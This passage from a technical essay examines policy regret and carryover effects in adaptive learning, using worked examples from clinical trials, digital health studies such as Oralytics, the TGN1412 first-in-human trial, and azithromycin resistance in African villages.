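Giving B to the first patient raises that patient's chance of success by 0.05 but lowers the expected number of successes among the other 9,999 patients by about 0.2. The gain exceeds the loss only when fewer than 2,500 patients remain, because 2,500 × 0.00002 = 0.05, so the best plan is to use A until that point and B afterward. Using B for the first 2,500 patients and A for the rest would give about 6,688 successes, which is fewer than never using B. Learners usually do most of their exploring early, when carryover can affect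 the most patients.

A pilot with fewer than about 5,000 patients would favour B, because always-B cures more people than always-A over a run that short. A randomised trial would favour B at any length, because patients in both groups are treated after the same uses of B. A hospital that split its first 2,000 patients evenly between the treatments would probably find B about 5 percentage points better. The trial would also lead to about 130 fewer successes over the whole run. The only sign of trouble would be a slow decline in both groups, which would look the same as passive drift.

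Policy regret can also miss a better plan. Measured against constant sequences, always choosing A has zero policy regret, although it produces 62 fewer successes than the best plan. Arora and colleagues extend their results to comparison sequences with a fixed number of switches, which would include this plan. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) goes further and compares the learner with strategies that can change over time and respond to the history of play. But a more flexible comparison isn't necessarily better. The best plan here saves B for the end, which makes sense only if nobody needs treatment after patient 10,000.

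### Holding an action until the past wears off

Policy regret can be sublinear if the loss on each round depends only on the current action and the $m$ actions before it, for some fixed $m$. Arora and colleagues call such an environment $m$-memory-bounded. A one-off loss from changing treatments is a case with $m = 1$, because it depends only on whether the current action is the same as the previous one.

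Their method turns any standard learning algorithm into one that can cope with such an environment:

1. The algorithm picks an action.
2. The system uses that action for a block of $\tau$ rounds, where $\tau$ is larger than $m$.
3. The system gives the algorithm the average loss over the block, as if the block had been a single round.
4. The algorithm updates and picks the action for the next block.

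If $R(J)$ bounds the original algorithm's external regret over $J$ rounds, the policy regret of the new method against any constant action is at most

$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The term $\tau R(T/\tau)$ is the regret from learning. The algorithm runs for only $T/\tau$ rounds, and each mistake lasts $\tau$ units. The term $Tm/\tau$ covers contamination, because the first $m$ units of each block are still affected by the previous block and could each add up to 1 to the regret. After those $m$ units, the environment responds as if the current action had been used from the beginning, as policy regret requires. The final $\tau$ allows for an unfinished block at the end.

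With $R(J) = \sqrt{J}$, a million units and a memory of 100, the best block length is about 3,400 units, because shorter blocks increase contamination and longer ones leave fewer chances to learn. Including the unfinished block in the calculation lowers the best length to about 3,200 but hardly changes the bound. With blocks of 3,400, learning contributes about 58,000 to the bound, contamination 29,000 and the unfinished block 3,400, for a total of about 91,000, or 0.09 per round. Without carryover, the same algorithm would have a bound of 1,000.

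The regret bound is so large because a million patients provide fewer than 300 observations. A clinic that starts 20 patients a day would have to keep each treatment for about 170 days before reconsidering it. The $\sqrt{J}$ bound is also optimistic. For EXP3, a widely used algorithm for such problems, Arora and colleagues quote a bound of $\sqrt{7Jk\log k}$ with $k$ actions. With two treatments, this roughly doubles the regret bound to 0.19 per round.

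Arora and colleagues point out that the method can run without knowing $m$, but their default block length for a learner with $R(J)=\sqrt{J}$ is $T^{1/3}$. That is 100 in this example, no longer than the memory, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Designers who know $m$ can choose a better block length. They can also discard the first $m$ results of each block so that the algorithm never sees the contaminated ones.

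Assigning treatments in blocks doesn't fix the problem in the two-treatment example, where the harm never wears off. Suppose the hospital alternates between A and B in blocks of 1,000 patients, and the average success rates in the first four blocks are 0.70 for A, 0.74 for B, 0.68 for A and 0.72 for B. Every B block has a higher success rate than the A blocks next to it, so the algorithm still learns to prefer B.

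### Why forgetting does not make the problem easy

With a fixed memory and blocks of the right length, policy regret grows like $T^{2/3}$. Arora and colleagues left open whether another method could improve on this rate. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) showed that no method can in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors, if the learner sees only the result of the action it took.

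Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had proved an earlier version that is easier to follow, in which losses can drift outside a fixed range. There are two actions, and each switch between them adds 1 to the learner's loss. The losses of both actions wander together at random, but one is always lower by $T^{-1/3}$. While the learner stays with one action, it observes only the random wandering, which doesn't show whether that action is the better one. Only switching provides that information, and detecting so small a gap takes about $T^{2/3}$ switches. Making those switches adds about $T^{2/3}$ to the loss, while not making them may add $T^{-1/3}$ on each of $T$ rounds, which also totals $T^{2/3}$.

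The next table gives the best achievable growth of policy regret, ignoring constants and logarithms, with the value for a million rounds in brackets.

| Environment | Learner sees only its own action's result | Learner sees every action's result |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't react | $\sqrt{T}$ (1,000) | $\sqrt{T}$ (1,000) |
| Charges for switching | $T^{2/3}$ (10,000) | $\sqrt{T}$ (1,000) |
| Reacts to the last $m$ actions, $m \geq 2$ | $T^{2/3}$ (10,000) | $T^{2/3}$ (10,000) |
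| Reacts to the whole history | $T$ (1,000,000) | $T$ (1,000,000) |

Seeing every action's result doesn't help when the environment remembers two or more actions. This is because the learner sees only what another drug would have done for this patient after the treatments that earlier patients actually received, while policy regret depends on what that drug would have done if everyone had received it.

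Kim and colleagues consider a learner that also sees, after each round, how every candidate would have done on that candidate's own history. With a bounded memory, policy regret then grows only like $\sqrt{T}$. For two candidates, a million rounds and a memory of 100, their bound is about 17,000, or 0.017 per round. A developer could arrange this for a coding agent by giving every candidate a separate copy of the workspace and running each copy through all the tasks, though that multiplies the computing bill. A hospital can't do the same because it can't duplicate its wards for each candidate.

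They also point out that carryover can be helpful. One configuration may leave code that makes the next one's job easier, and a learner that rarely switches loses that benefit. In their controlled simulations, increasing the block length from 1 to 16 lowered the excess loss when mixed histories were harmful and raised it when they were beneficial. A designer who uses blocks is therefore assuming that the carryover from switching does more harm than good.

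### Loans, patrols and delayed impact

*Bandit Learning with Delayed Impact of Actions* (Tang, Ho and Liu, 2020) studies effects that build up and fade gradually rather than stopping after $m$ rounds. In one example, a bank decides how to divide its lending among social groups. If it keeps rejecting applicants from one group, that group's economic position may worsen, making its members less able to repay later loans. In another, police divide their patrols among districts, and the crime rate in each district depends on how often officers have patrolled it.

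Each of the $K$ groups is an arm, the usual term for an option in this kind of problem. If $p_k(s)$ is the probability of choosing group $k$ in round $s$, the accumulated impact on that group by round $t$ is

$$f_k(t) = \frac{p_k(t) + \gamma\, p_k(t-1) + \gamma^2\, p_k(t-2) + \cdots + \gamma^{t-1}\, p_k(1)}{1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots + \gamma^{t-1}}.$$

The impact is an average of past decisions that gives more weight to recent ones. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly a decision's weight shrinks. A decision has less than 1% of its original weight after 44 rounds with $\gamma = 0.9$, and after about 460 rounds with $\gamma = 0.99$. The average reward from a group depends on this impact in a way the learner doesn't know. Tang and colleagues compare the learner with the best fixed mix of groups, scored on the impact that mix would have had, so their regret is policy regret,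 although they don't call it that.

They prove that standard algorithms suffer linear regret if they ignore how past choices affect later rewards. The proof covers Thompson sampling and a family of methods that includes upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms. These methods estimate each arm's average reward and gradually favour the arm that seems best. In one version of their two-arm example, the best mix uses arm 1 for 80% of rounds and arm 2 for 20%. Arm 1 then yields 1 per use and arm 2 yields 0.5, for an average of 0.9. An algorithm that treats these rewards as fixed estimates that arm 1 is better and uses it every round. This overuse lowers arm 1's reward to 0.8, but that is still higher than the 0.5 recorded for arm 2, so the algorithm never goes back to arm 2. Compared with the best mix, it loses 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

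Their own algorithm divides the run into phases and keeps the mix fixed within each phase. It ignores the rewards from the first part of each phase, while the effects of the previous mix fade, and uses the rest to estimate how good the current mix is. Its regret is of order $KT^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove a matching lower bound.

The method also works for other patterns of impact if the impact settles quickly when the learner repeats the same action. Quick settling seems more plausible for patrols than for loans, since a family that can't get a mortgage may still be poorer a generation later. In the model, that would mean a $\gamma$ very close to 1 and extremely long phases. The regret these phases add doesn't appear in the formula $KT^{2/3}$, which assumes $\gamma$ is constant.

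### Opponents who remember across resets

Sometimes the environment includes people or programs with their own goals. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) study this setting in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, and first give an example in which a sensible strategy has high external regret. If the learner's last two actions were the same, it earns one half for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If they differed, it earns nothing. Never switching earns one half per round, and no strategy averages more in the long run. But with that history held fixed, a different action would have earned 1 in every round, so external regret grows in proportion to $T$. They state that in such a case no sequence of actions can do well on both external and policy regret. That seems too strong for the example as they sketch it, since playing each action twice in turn also averages one half and has no regret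 of either kind.

They are more optimistic about opponents who are also learning. If both sides use algorithms that have low external regret and change their behaviour only gradually, both also have low policy regret. This is encouraging for a service whose users adapt slowly. But policy regret in this result is defined by changing only the learner's last $m$ actions, so it would not detect damage that took more than $m$ rounds to appear.

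Later work applies policy regret to settings much closer to the episodic model. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, considers a learner and an opponent who each see only part of the game's state. Every episode starts from the same distribution, but the opponent's behaviour depends on the learner's policies in the last $m$ episodes, as when attackers adapt to a company's security measures. This setting meets condition 1 for independent episodes, because earlier actions don't affect the starting state, but it fails condition 2, because they do affect the dynamics.

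Arora's algorithm builds a model of both the world and the opponent, then picks the policy that looks best under the most favourable model consistent with the data. After each policy change, it discards $m-1$ warm-up episodes while the opponent adjusts. It then keeps the policy for up to twice the previous limit, but stops early if the results contradict the model. Over a million episodes, this schedule needs only about 20 policy changes. With $m = 100$, these changes take about 2,000 warm-up episodes, plus 99 for each early stop.

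Policy regret then grows like $\sqrt{T}$, and Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate. This is consistent with the $T^{2/3}$ result of Dekel and colleagues because Arora assumes more about the environment. The opponent must follow a fixed rule and respond similarly to similar policies, while the hard cases for $T^{2/3}$ rely on losses that drift. The $\sqrt{T}$ rate describes only how much data the learner needs. Arora notes that choosing the policy is computationally hard in general, even when the learner already knows the model.

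### Which effects fade

In these theorems, the memory length $m$ is counted in units, not days. If an effect lasts 30 days, $m$ is 600 at a clinic with 20 patients a day and 30 million on a website with a million visits a day. A busier service also has a larger $T$. When $R(J) = \sqrt{J}$, the two increases cancel out because the blocking bound per unit depends only on $m/T$, the fraction of the deployment that the effect lasts.

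Over a ten-year run, the bound is about 0.13 per unit if the effect lasts one day and about 0.44 if it lasts a month, with blocks of roughly six months in the latter case. If the effect lasts longer than about 7% of the run, or eight months, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. More patients per day would not improve any of these figures.

Some carryover effects are short enough for this to work. Most drugs leave the body within days or weeks, so a returning patient may be starting almost fresh. A viewer who is tired of crime dramas may want another next month. The disruption from changing a hospital's standard treatment ends once the staff are used to the new one. In a test on conversations about databases, Kim and colleagues could limit the influence of earlier choices to four rounds because every dialogue ended in a reset.

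Other effects last as long as the deployment. A worn motor doesn't recover when the robot slows down, and someone who has deleted an app may never come back. Bad code that an agent wrote in its first week stays in the workspace until somebody fixes it. To establish a bounded memory, the whole system has to forget, including the way it selects and evaluates tasks. Kim and colleagues warn that forgetting in a cache, a temporary store of recent data, is not enough.

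Resistant bacteria and public trust are harder to classify because they may return to earlier levels after the cause stops, but over months or years. Arora extends the $\sqrt{T}$ result to memories that fade at a constant rate $\gamma$, with an effective length of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 episodes for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,000 for $\gamma = 0.999$. A designer who slightly underestimates $\gamma$ could choose a warm-up that is far too short.

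Another option is to let the carryover last forever but limit its size. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory, provided that the total sensitivity of the losses to past actions is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$. The two-treatment example far exceeds this limit. Over 10,000 patients, $\sqrt{T}$ is 100, but the accumulated harm from always-B is about 1,000 successes, even though no single use of B lowers any patient's chance of success by more than 0.00002.

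## Patients in adaptive trials and digital health studies

A patient comes closest to being an independent episode when the illness is not infectious, patients enrol separately, and researchers can measure the outcome soon after treatment. Digital programmes that help people look after their own health often meet these conditions. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a planned trial of 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients, each taking part for about 36 weeks. A learning algorithm will personalise the support for about half of them. Each patient first wears an activity tracker for roughly a week, so researchers will be able to see whether later patients start out less active than earlier ones, although the tracker data won't show why.

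### A patient and a care partner as one episode

In ADAPTS HCT, the trial behind *Dyadic Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm works with each dyad, an adolescent patient and a care partner, for the 14 weeks after the patient's transplant. It decides every day whether to send the patient a motivational message, and every week whether to suggest the dyad's joint game. The reward reflects how reliably the patient takes the prescribed medication. The paper argues that the dyads are independent because they join the trial separately.

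Dyads that join separately can still come into contact, since two that join a week apart are in the trial together for 13 weeks. *Exploring Strategies for a Digital Tool to Support Medication Adherence*, a study of what such patients and their care partners want from an app, recruited its participants from a large academic medical centre. If a trial did the same, families could meet in the waiting room and discuss the treatment. A better argument for conditions 1 and 2 is that the treatment, a message on a phone, acts mainly on the people who read it, and neither the illness nor the medication passes from one family to another.

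Condition 4 should hold too, because the app's treatment of earlier patients doesn't affect whether new patients need transplants. Condition 3 is more doubtful. A message that leads to the patient taking the medication but starts a family argument counts as a success, unless the argument affects later doses. Complications that appear after week 14 don't count.

Condition 5 is hard to meet in a trial of reasonable length. The published algorithm completes one dyad's 14 weeks before it starts the next. *Generalized Linear Markov Decision Process* (2025) includes a simulation of 25 dyads modelled on the trial. Treating that many one at a time would take almost seven years. In practice dyads have to overlap, so the algorithm must start treating some before the outcomes of others are available.

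The regret bound also assumes a kind of independence between weeks. The relationship between patient and care partner may change from week to week, but the proof assumes that the algorithm's actions do not affect that change. This assumption is odd in a trial whose weekly game is supposed to strengthen the relationship. The paper defends it on the grounds that the data are too noisy to model effects that last beyond a week, and reports simulations in which the algorithm does well even when such effects exist.

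With this assumption, the bound on regret grows like $H^3\sqrt{KW}$, where $H$ is the 7 days in a week, $W$ is the 14 weeks and $K$ is the number of dyads. Without it, the same method of proof gives $(HW)^3\sqrt{K}$, which is about 730 times larger. Even the smaller bound is too loose to be informative for a trial of this size. For 25 dyads it is about 6,400, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of states, while the largest possible regret is 2,450, or 1 per dyad per day of treatment. The trial would need more than 170 dyads for the bound to fall below the largest possible regret. The simulations are therefore better evidence for the algorithm than the theorem is.

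### Drift in response-adaptive trials

Differences between early and late enrollees can undermine a trial even if patients don't affect one another. The learner doesn't cause this passive drift, so the reset remains intact. But the drift is a problem for response-adaptive randomisation, where the chance of receiving each treatment changes as results come in.

Response-adaptive trials usually aim to give more of their own patients the better treatment. In *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023) simulate a trial of 200 patients with success rates of 0.25 for one treatment and 0.35 for the other. Equal randomisation produces 60 successes on average, while the best of the adaptive rules, the Gittins index, produces about 66. It accounts for how each patient's result could improve the treatment of later patients in the same trial.

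A famous early trial of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, shows the drawback. One critically ill baby received conventional treatment and died, while 11 received ECMO and survived. Few people found a comparison group of one baby convincing, and the imbalance was one reason for a second trial with fixed randomisation.

Another problem is drift, a change in patients' success rate during the trial. Researchers normally choose a statistical test that wrongly declares a difference between two equally good treatments in about 5% of trials. Robertson and colleagues report this false-positive rate for a two-arm trial of 100 patients, randomised in groups of ten. Both treatments are equally good throughout, but their shared success rate may rise by up to 0.24 between the first group and the last.

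| Allocation rule | False positives without drift | False positives with a rise of 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | About 5% | About 5% |
| Rule designed to preserve statistical power | Just above 5% | Just above 5% |
| Thompson sampling, tuned to start cautiously | About 9% | Almost 15% |
| Forward-looking Gittins index | 5% | Almost 25% |

To see why, suppose the success rate of both treatments is 0.35 in the first half of the trial and 0.49 in the second. The algorithm splits the first 50 patients evenly, but A does better by chance, so 45 of the last 50 patients receive A. Even without counting that early luck, A's expected success rate over the whole trial is about 0.44 and B's is about 0.37, only because a larger share of A's patients came late. Equal randomisation avoids this because both treatments get the same share of late patients.

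Regret does not measure these errors, because the two treatments are equally good for every patient and no allocation is worse than any other. Even the rule with a false positive rate of almost 25% has zero regret. The harm comes later, if doctors adopt an expensive new treatment that is no better than the old one.

### Correcting for drift

Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017) produced these figures by simulation in *Response-adaptive designs for binary responses*, where they also tried several corrections. For trials with two treatments, they recommend a randomisation test.

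1. Keep the patients' outcomes exactly as they occurred, in the same order.
2. Run the allocation rule again on those outcomes, drawing new random treatment assignments, as if the treatments made no difference.
3. Calculate the apparent difference between the treatments, and repeat the whole process several hundred times.
4. Declare a real difference only if the trial's own result is more extreme than nearly all of the re-runs.

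The outcomes already contain the drift, so every re-run includes it. Nobody has to know the drift's size or shape. With 500 re-runs per trial, the false-positive rate stayed just below 5% at every level of drift that Villar and colleagues tested.

The test is much worse at finding real differences. In a trial of 150 patients with success rates of 0.3 and 0.7 and no drift, it detected the better treatment 61% of the time, compared with 81% for a conventional test on the same adaptive design and 99% with equal randomisation. But the adaptive design produced about 22 more successes than equal randomisation. Whether detecting the better treatment matters more than those extra successes depends on how many people outside the trial will need the treatment later. Nearly everyone who could benefit from a treatment for a common heart disease is outside the trial, while many of the patients with a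 rare childhood cancer may be in it.

The randomisation test also relies on the reset, so it corrects for passive drift but not for carryover. It reuses the observed outcomes, which makes sense only if the same patients would have had the same outcomes under different allocations. Suppose two antibiotics work equally well for the person who takes them, but one breeds resistance that harms later patients. A different allocation would then have changed the later outcomes, and the re-runs would no longer show what chance alone could produce.

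For trials with several treatments, Villar and colleagues recommend reserving a minimum share of patients for the control, which is the existing standard treatment. They simulated a three-arm trial of 200 patients in which one new treatment was better and the mix of patients changed over time. The Gittins rule produced 135 successes but detected the better treatment only 37% of the time. Reserving patients for the control reduced successes to 126 but raised the detection rate to 77%. Equal randomisation produced 117 successes and detected the better treatment 70% of the time.

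These analyses also adjusted for the patient characteristic that was drifting. In a similar trial with no real difference between treatments, this adjustment reduced the unprotected rule's false positive rate from about 17% to 6%. The adjustment works only if investigators measured that characteristic.

It is unclear how often drift is large enough to matter. Villar and colleagues mention a lung cancer trial, BATTLE-1, that recruited for three years and enrolled more smokers towards the end. They conclude that drift is a serious concern only if it changes the success probability by more than 25%. If they mean a relative change, even a rise from 0.30 to 0.38 would exceed that threshold.

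### Oralytics and the shared algorithm

Nearly every digital health trial also departs from the episodic model because its participants overlap in time. Oralytics, a trial at dental clinics in Los Angeles, used a learning algorithm to encourage people to brush their teeth properly. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that the trial enrolled 79 people, about five every two weeks, and gave each of them an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm decided whether to send each person a prompt through a phone app. At that enrolment rate, about 25 people would be in the trial at once, which is consistent with the 23 and 24 participants affected by two server failures.

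The algorithm is a contextual bandit, which treats each decision as a one-step episode. This implies that a morning prompt has no effect on that evening's brushing. But people get used to prompts and start to ignore them, so Trella and colleagues included in the state the number of prompts the person had received over the past week, weighted toward recent ones. They also added to the reward an estimate of how a prompt would affect the person's later states and rewards. The reward is therefore lower for a prompt that improves brushing today but makes tomorrow's prompt less effective.

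With these adjustments, a one-step model can account for carryover within a participant. But the designers had to set the size of the delayed effect themselves, using an approximation they tuned in advance. If they set it too low, the algorithm would send too many prompts and record each as a success.

The designers also chose to pool everyone's data. The algorithm used one set of parameters for all participants and updated it every Sunday morning using all the data observed so far. Each person supplied only 140 decisions, and brushing varies a lot from day to day, so an algorithm that learned about each person separately would have had little information to learn from.

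Trella and colleagues later tested this choice in a simulation built from the data of 72 participants. They excluded the other seven because an engineering fault had spoiled their records. The average brushing score was 69.7 with pooling and 69.4 without. They conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but the improvement is less than half a percent, and there was no clear difference for the quarter of participants who brushed worst.

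Pooling makes one person's data depend on another's. If the first ten participants respond well to evening prompts, participant 60 will receive more of them. This dependence does not harm a regret bound, because participant 60's potential outcomes stay the same. It does affect what researchers can conclude from the data afterwards.

### Confidence intervals after pooling

After a trial, researchers usually report an estimated effect with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated trials. The usual calculation treats 500 participants as 500 independent observations. With a pooled algorithm, chance results among the early participants change the treatment of everyone who follows, so they don't average out as the trial grows, and the usual interval is too narrow.

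Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022), in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, used simulated trials to show that the usual 95% confidence intervals can be much too narrow. Each trial had 50 decisions per person, and earlier treatments had lasting effects that both the algorithm and the later analysis left out. With 500 people, the intervals contained the correct value 93.3% of the time in the mildest setting, but only 45.9% of the time when the lasting effects were strong and the algorithm reacted sharply to new data. Recruiting more people didn't help, since the figure in that same setting was 54.9% with only 50 people.

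Their repair adds the algorithm's own uncertainty to the calculation. For a single estimated quantity, the usual method measures the variation between people by averaging $\psi_i^2$, where $\psi_i$ is person $i$'s direct contribution to the error in the estimate. The repaired version averages

$$\Bigl(\psi_i + \dot{\Psi}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} M_t\,\phi_{i,t}\Bigr)^{2}.$$

Here $\phi_{i,t}$ is person $i$'s contribution to the error in what the algorithm had learned by decision $t$. The factor $\dot{\Psi}M_t$ converts that error into its effect on the final estimate. So each person now contributes in two ways, through their own data and through their influence on how the algorithm treated everybody. If the analysis uses a correct model of the outcomes, every $M_t$ is zero and the two methods agree in large trials. Zhang and colleagues consider a correct model rare in digital health.

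In the setting where the usual intervals did worst, the repaired intervals contained the correct value 95.25% of the time with 500 people and 90.9% with 50. The method requires the algorithm to keep a minimum probability of choosing each action and to change its probabilities smoothly as data come in. The second requirement suits Oralytics, which uses a smooth curve to turn its estimates into probabilities.

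The proof also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't change another's potential outcomes. It therefore covers dependence caused by the algorithm, but not dependence between participants who influence each other directly, such as two who live together and remind each other to brush.

### TGN1412 and outcomes that come too late

In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an immune-stimulating antibody that had never been tested in humans. The men were almost perfectly independent as episodes, because one man's infusion could not change how the next man's body would respond, but the trial had a problem with condition 5.

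The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) reconstructs the timing of the six infusions, which began about 12 minutes apart on average, from 8:00 to 9:00. Symptoms began one to two hours after the infusions, by which time all six men had received the drug. By midnight all six needed intensive care. *TGN1412*, a later review, says the first reactions came only minutes after the infusion, but the Society's report cites a published account of the volunteers' illness for its timing.

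The men's immune systems had released a flood of cytokines, the molecules that drive inflammation. All six survived, some with permanent injuries. The researchers had foreseen this type of reaction and judged the risk low. According to the Royal Statistical Society, neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the plan to treat the volunteers in such quick succession.

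A learner that stops at the first bad outcome loses one unit if it sees each outcome before treating the next person. If five more people receive the drug before the first outcome arrives, it loses six. In general, if $\delta$ more people receive a harmful treatment before the first outcome arrives, the treatment can injure all of them before the learner has any reason to stop.

The extra term for delay in Howson and colleagues' regret bound would be about 10 here, with one step, one state, two actions (drug and placebo) and a delay of five people. That is negligible when averaged over a million patients, but averaging doesn't reduce the harm to the first few. The first group in the TGN1412 trial had eight people, two of whom received a placebo, so a bound of 10 would have allowed harm to all six who received the drug.

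The British government asked experts to review trials of this kind. According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, they recommended giving the first dose to one person and waiting long enough for a reaction to develop before treating anyone else. Researchers now call this sentinel dosing. The Royal Statistical Society recommended that every protocol for a first trial in humans justify the interval between volunteers and state how long safety-related laboratory results take to arrive. *Living in LALA land*, a history of such antibodies, credits the expert group with considerable influence on how researchers ran later trials.

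Waiting between participants reduces the number of people exposed before a reaction appears. The TGN1412 trial planned to treat 32 volunteers in four groups of eight. Treating one member of each group a day before the rest would have added four days. Treating everyone a day apart would have taken about a month. Either plan would probably have injured one man instead of six, provided the first man treated received the drug and not the placebo.

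A delay matters more when the decisions made during it can do more harm. In Oralytics, 25 people with two decisions a day produced about 350 decisions between weekly Sunday updates. That is far more than the five infusions in London, but a badly timed prompt about toothbrushing does very little harm.

Adaptive trials can also tolerate long delays in results if the only goal is to find the better treatment. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations in which power was essentially unaffected as long as more than 60% of the results were available by the end of recruitment. If no results arrive by then, the trial can't adapt, and researchers may have to substitute an earlier measurement. A trial can meet the 60% threshold and still expose many people to a harmful treatment before the first bad result arrives.

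Sentinel dosing also depends on harm appearing quickly. If a drug's harm took a month to appear, treating 32 volunteers one at a time would take more than two and a half years. For harm that takes years to appear, such as some cancers, no practical gap between volunteers would be long enough.

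## Patients who share bacteria, wards and clinicians

The toothbrushing prompts and the London infusions acted almost entirely on the people who received them, but antibiotics also act on bacteria that move between people.

### How an antibiotic reaches later patients

An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones with less competition. Some of the resistant bacteria spread to other people, directly or through contaminated surfaces, and the drug works less well on the infections these bacteria cause. Resistance usually slows bacterial growth when the drug is absent, so the resistant share of the bacteria can fall after prescribing stops. If it falls quickly, a memory-bounded model may be a reasonable approximation.

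*Social learning of prescribing behavior can promote population optimum of antibiotic use* (Chen and Fu, 2018) models a susceptible and a resistant strain that compete to infect the same population. In its main case, the resistant strain stays rare while doctors prescribe antibiotics to less than a critical share of patients, and takes over once they exceed that share. Prescribing could therefore stay below the threshold during a pilot of a learning system but cross it in a full rollout.

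Bacteria can also pass from one patient to the next through a hospital bed. *The role of the hospital bed in hospital-onset Clostridioides difficile* reports a study of over 25,000 hospital encounters. Patients were at higher risk of *C. difficile*, which causes severe diarrhoea, if an earlier occupant of their bed had carried it. The paper also cites research on critically ill patients at one hospital, where the risk was 2.35 times as high if an earlier occupant of the room had the infection (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 4.54). These figures show that infections pass between successive occupants, but carryover from prescribing includes only the infections that a different prescription for the earlier patient would have prevented.

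### Azithromycin and resistance in Niger

The best randomised evidence comes from programmes in Africa that give the antibiotic azithromycin to young children, sick or not, to reduce deaths. The trials assign whole villages to azithromycin or a placebo. In Niger, the MORDOR trial covered 594 villages and offered the assigned treatment every six months to all children aged 1 to 59 months. Azithromycin reduced child deaths by 18% over two years.

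Researchers monitored resistance in another 30 villages, 15 in each group. After two years, they tested pneumococcus, a bacterium that lives in the nose and throat and can cause pneumonia (Doan, Arzika and colleagues, 2019, *Macrolide Resistance in MORDOR I*). On average, 12.3% (95% interval 5.7 to 20.0) of samples from azithromycin villages were resistant to macrolides, the drug family that includes azithromycin, compared with 2.9% (0 to 6.1) from placebo villages. Genes for macrolide resistance were also more common in the children's gut bacteria, at 68.1% in azithromycin villages and 46.3% in placebo villages.

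A year later the gap in pneumococcus was smaller. Hazel, Arzika and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Trends in Phenotypic Macrolide and Nonmacrolide Resistance for Streptococcus pneumoniae*, report resistance of 14.6% in azithromycin villages and 8.9% in placebo villages, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they combined all three annual measurements, resistance was significantly higher in the azithromycin villages.

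The gap narrowed mainly because resistance in the placebo villages rose from 2.9% to 8.9%. Hazel and colleagues suggest that children from the two groups of villages may have mixed at school, or that antibiotic use may have increased everywhere. Mixing would be interference between villages, and it would make the trial understate the harm. If the whole rise came from treated villages, the true effect of azithromycin would be about 11.7 percentage points, twice the measured 5.7.

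The difference lasted in the gut. Doan, Worden and colleagues (2020) found in *Selection of Macrolide and Non-Macrolide Resistance with Mass Azithromycin Distribution* that azithromycin villages had 7.4 times as much genetic material for macrolide resistance at 36 months (4.0 to 17.9) and 7.5 times as much at 48 months (4.0 to 21.7). Genes for resistance to beta-lactams, the antibiotics that health workers in the region prescribe most, were 2.1 times as abundant at 36 months, but the difference was no longer clear at 48 months.

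These results show that treatment changes a village's bacteria, but not how much of the change passes between children. Most of the sampled children had taken azithromycin themselves, perhaps several times. If each child is a unit, resistance from a child's own earlier doses is an effect within that unit.

Doan, Worden and colleagues also note that the drug's effect on mortality grew over the first two years, while resistance was building up. A learner rewarded for preventing child deaths would have received no sign of a problem in that time. The resistance may have done little harm, or it may have harmed people whose outcomes the trial didn't record, such as an adult with a resistant infection in a distant hospital.

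### People who did not take the drug

A cleaner test of carryover is whether resistance also rises in people who never took azithromycin. Peterson, Arzika and colleagues (2024, *Assessment of Spillover of Antimicrobial Resistance to Untreated Children 7–12 Years Old*) tested 1,103 children in the MORDOR villages who were too old for treatment. Resistance genes were more common in the azithromycin villages, but this was already true before the trial, and the adjusted difference was not significant. Living with a treated child made no clear difference either.

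The LAKANA trial in Mali treated only infants aged 1 to 11 months, for two years, and found no reduction in deaths. Juma, Luoma and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of antimicrobial resistance in the LAKANA trial of azithromycin administration*, compared resistance in 58 villages that received either a placebo or azithromycin two or four times a year. They sampled children aged 49 to 59 months, who never received the drug in the trial, and children aged 4 to 14 months.

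Juma and colleagues describe the younger group as treated, but they made their main comparison for it about a year after the last round of treatment. Children under one at that visit were born after treatment stopped. Any effect in most of this group must therefore have come from treating earlier children, so the comparison is an unusually direct test of carryover.

| Group and measure | Azithromycin villages | Placebo villages | Difference in points (95% interval) |
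|---|---|---|---|
| Niger, aged 7–12 years, resistance genes in nose and throat | 17.1% | 10.2% | 3.4 after adjustment (−4.1 to 10.8) |
| Mali, aged 49–59 months, resistant pneumococcus, twice-yearly treatment | 11.8% | 14.7% | −2.8 (−10.1 to 4.4) |
| Mali, same age, four treatments a year | 15.6% | 14.7% | 0.8 (−7.8 to 9.3) |
| Mali, aged 4–14 months a year after treatment ended, twice-yearly | 14.5% | 13.4% | 1.0 (−4.7 to 6.8) |
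| Mali, same age, four treatments a year | 17.2% | 13.4% | 3.8 (−3.3 to 10.9) |

None of these comparisons showed clear spillover to untreated people. Results for *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, were similar in Mali. The largest difference, 4.0 points (−0.7 to 8.7), was again among the youngest children in villages with four treatments a year.

The trials could easily have missed a modest effect. Peterson and colleagues could reliably detect a difference of about 16 points. Juma and colleagues set out to rule out an increase of 10 points, which is large when the placebo figure is about 14%. They ruled out such an increase for twice-yearly treatment, but not for pneumococcus with four treatments a year. Data like these would not reveal carryover as small as the 2 points after 1,000 uses in the earlier two-treatment example.

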